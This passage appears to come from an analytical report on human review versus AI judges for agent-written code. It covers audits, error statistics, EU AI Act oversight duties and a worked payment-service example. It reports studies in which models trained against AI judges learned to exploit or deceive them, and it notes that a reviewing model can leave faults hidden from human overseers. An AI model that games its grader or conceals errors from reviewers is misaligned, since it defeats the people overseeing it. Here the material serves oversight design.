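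Gorbett and colleagues offer a supplementary check that takes little effort and doesn't require knowing the right answers. The auditor asks both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "this change can charge a customer twice" and "this change cannot charge a customer twice". If both models accept both claims, they share an error. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, so it gives a minimum for how many errors they share, not an estimate.

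### Training against the judge

A model in training has thousands of chances to produce outputs that its judge wrongly rewards. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small models against AI judges that reason before scoring. The trained models also earned high scores from stronger judges, but by producing outputs that deceived those judges. So using a better judge at the end of training might not have revealed the problem.

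A judge's high accuracy on ordinary answers gives little protection against exploitation. Before training, *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) measured how often the starting model produced each kind of bad answer and how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 of the main runs where the model learned to exploit its judge, it first exploited the weakness with the highest product of these two rates. The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict exploitation. The models were small, and the researchers had deliberately taught them some of the bad answers, but the result suggests a practical way to audit a judge before any harm occurs.

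Replacing the judge with a person would not solve this. Wen and colleagues found the same kind of learning when the reward imitated hurried human judgements, and one of Lyu and colleagues' training runs needed 76,800 judgements, far too many for anyone to make carefully. The evidence supports checking a sample of outputs during training and keeping the results out of the reward, so that the model cannot learn to please the auditor. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) proposes another check, which involves giving the model conflicting beliefs about what its grader wants and what other people want, then observing which it follows.

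### Questions about what people want

Some review steps, such as judging whether a reply to a bereaved customer is kind, have no correct answer apart from what people would accept. An AI could learn to predict people's answers, and its predictions might be more consistent than any one person's answers. But the predictions are reliable only as of their last check against real people, whose views change and who may not yet have considered a new kind of case.

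People also disagree, and an automated judge can hide that. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three human examiners gave one essay from a Thai law exam scores of 1, 7 and 8, while three AI judges gave it between 5.5 and 6. A designer who picks the AI judge that agrees best with the examiners' average would reject one that shared the reading of the examiner who gave a 1. More capable models did not move towards that reading. The study's disagreement is among three people over a few contested answers, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

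The argument supports having people write the standard, settle contested cases and hear complaints, but it gives little reason to have them score every routine answer that nobody disputes.

### Who checks the judge

Somebody has to measure an automated judge's accuracy, and another AI is a poor choice if it shares the judge's errors. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrate models weaker than themselves, because they accept wrong answers they would also have given, and underrate stronger models, because they reject right answers to questions they would have got wrong. A company that used its current model to judge a stronger successor would therefore underrate the new model.

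Kohli reports a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that, when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, correcting for the judge's bias can at most halve the number of trusted human labels needed. This limit matters because some developers train models on an AI judge's scores before checking how well the judge agrees with people. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) describes one such case and acknowledges that it did not yet have independent measurements of that agreement.

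An audit can be small when the errors are common. For *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), three researchers rated 150 responses for harm without seeing the AI judge's scores. The judge's agreement with them was 0.786, compared with 0.807 among the researchers, but it rated some kinds of response as less harmful than they did. They therefore trusted it to track changes in harm during training, but not to measure the absolute level. The audit also has to cover each kind of work. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, the classifier that made 5,000 judgements for six cents matched the human label on 62.0% of ratings in one set of dialogue replies, about as often as a human rater did. On learners' essays it matched 13.4%, compared with 51.4% for a human rater.

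Rare faults are much harder to audit. If a judge catches all n faults in a sample, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n, so showing that it misses fewer than 1% takes around 300 faults. If one change in 100 is faulty, finding that many faults means carefully examining about 30,000 random changes. Planting faults is a quicker way to get 300.

Choosing between reviewing everything and auditing a sample partly means deciding how to use the same hours. In 500 hours, people can spend three minutes on each of 10,000 changes or a full hour on each of 500. An hour is long enough to find a subtle fault and work out why the judge missed it, and correcting the judge then protects every later change. But an audit usually finds the fault after the change has gone live, so review before approval is more valuable where a fault would cause a large loss that nobody could undo.

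### The moving bottleneck

Supporters of automation can also argue that fixing one human weakness just exposes the next. In the invented payment example, once a tool raises recognition from 0.5 to 0.8, the weakest stage is looking, at 0.6, so the company needs a second tool and perhaps a third.

If the other stages stay as they were, a repair that moves the bottleneck still helps, and it makes the next repair more valuable. The first repair lifts the catch rate from 23% to 37%, and raising the probability of looking to 0.9 would then lift it to 55%. Without the first repair, the second would have added 12 points instead of 18.

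The objection has more force when the repair itself weakens another stage. Marks on mammograms reduced the searching radiologists had to do but gave them thousands of false marks to dismiss. The aids tested by Shi and colleagues reduced the share of the AI's errors that committees corrected from more than a third to about a fifth. Each repair also tends to hand more of the work to an AI. After several repairs, a model finds the evidence, points to the lines and describes the danger, so its judgement still determines what the reviewer knows even though its verdict is no longer shown. If the model misses the same problems as the agent that wrote the code, the reviewer may never see the retry rule.

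Jain and colleagues' selected quotations are a counterexample, since they did no harm on sentences the AI judged wrongly. But that model had no reason to hide anything. A safer design selects evidence by a fixed rule, such as showing every call to an outside company, or takes it from records the agent didn't write. With either design, the company should measure c before and after each repair to see whether reviewers still correct as many of the AI's errors.

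### What EU law requires

Some companies will not be free to remove the person. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit, education and the courts. A coding agent working on a shop's payment service would probably fall outside it. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design these systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

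- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- stop it safely.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations using an AI system to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

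As worded, Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every output, except in remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from a camera. There, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although national or EU law can waive this for police, border and asylum work. The Article therefore allows both what Gaube and colleagues call real-time oversight, in which people correct single outputs, and what they call systemic oversight, in which people monitor how the system behaves over many cases. They warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

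The clause on automation bias is the weakest protection of the five. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, treat it as an attempt to de-bias human oversight, but the physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour AI course still scored lower when ChatGPT's advice contained errors. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, reads the Article as requiring people who can actually override the system, and points out that a regulator mostly sees procedure, such as who was assigned and how they were trained. Bauer runs a compliance firm and so has a commercial interest, but the point is sound. Overseers' results on planted errors would be much better evidence of effective oversight than a training certificate. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement has no effect on whether a system counts as high-risk, so adding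 a reviewer would not avoid the rules.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include the examples above, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into regulated products.

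### Deciding for one review step

A company can settle most of this with measurements it could collect in a few weeks.

1. Check whether a law or contract requires a person at this step. If the step concerns what people want, have people set the standard even if an AI will apply it.
2. Estimate the cost of a miss, a false alarm and an hour of review, and note which misses nobody could undo. If a backup or a spending limit would make a miss reversible, add it first.
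3. Test the AI judge and the reviewers separately on the same cases. Include sound work, planted faults and real faults that the AI confidently accepted, with experts who have plenty of time setting the right answers.
4. Calculate c and d, weighted by cost. If reviewers do more good than harm on all cases, or on a group that a simple rule can pick out, keep them on those cases. Leave the step alone if a change would gain too little to repay the work.
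5. If reviewers fail this test, find the stage at which they miss the AI's errors, build an aid for it and test again. Keep the aid if reviewers now pass.
6. If they still fail, automate the step and spend some of the saved hours on audits. If the AI also misses too much for the harm involved, don't let the agent take the action at all.
7. Repeat the test when the agent, the judge or the reviewers change.

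For the payment service, suppose agents submit 10,000 changes a year, of which 100 are faulty. An AI reviewer catches 80 of the faults, wrongly rejects 200 sound changes and accepts the other 9,720, including 20 faulty ones. The table compares two ways of adding a payments engineer, again with invented numbers. In the second, the engineer sees only changes that touch the call to the card processor, along with a display that compares charges with orders.

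| | Every accepted change, no aid | Processor changes, with the display |
|---|---|---|
| Changes reviewed | 9,720 | 400 |
| Faults caught | 5 of 20 | 8 of 12 |
| Sound changes wrongly rejected | 194 | 4 |
| Hours | 1,620 | 100 |

Reviewing every change takes 324 hours per fault caught and introduces far more errors than it removes, while reviewing only the processor changes takes 12.5 hours per fault and removes twice as many errors as it introduces. The company should therefore assist the engineer on those 400 changes and leave the other 9,320 to the AI reviewer. Those 9,320 changes still contain eight faults, and a careful audit of a random 100 would probably find none of them, so the company would also have to test the AI reviewer with planted faults. If the engineer always agreed with the display, the company could turn the display into an automatic test and take the engineer off the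 processor changes too.
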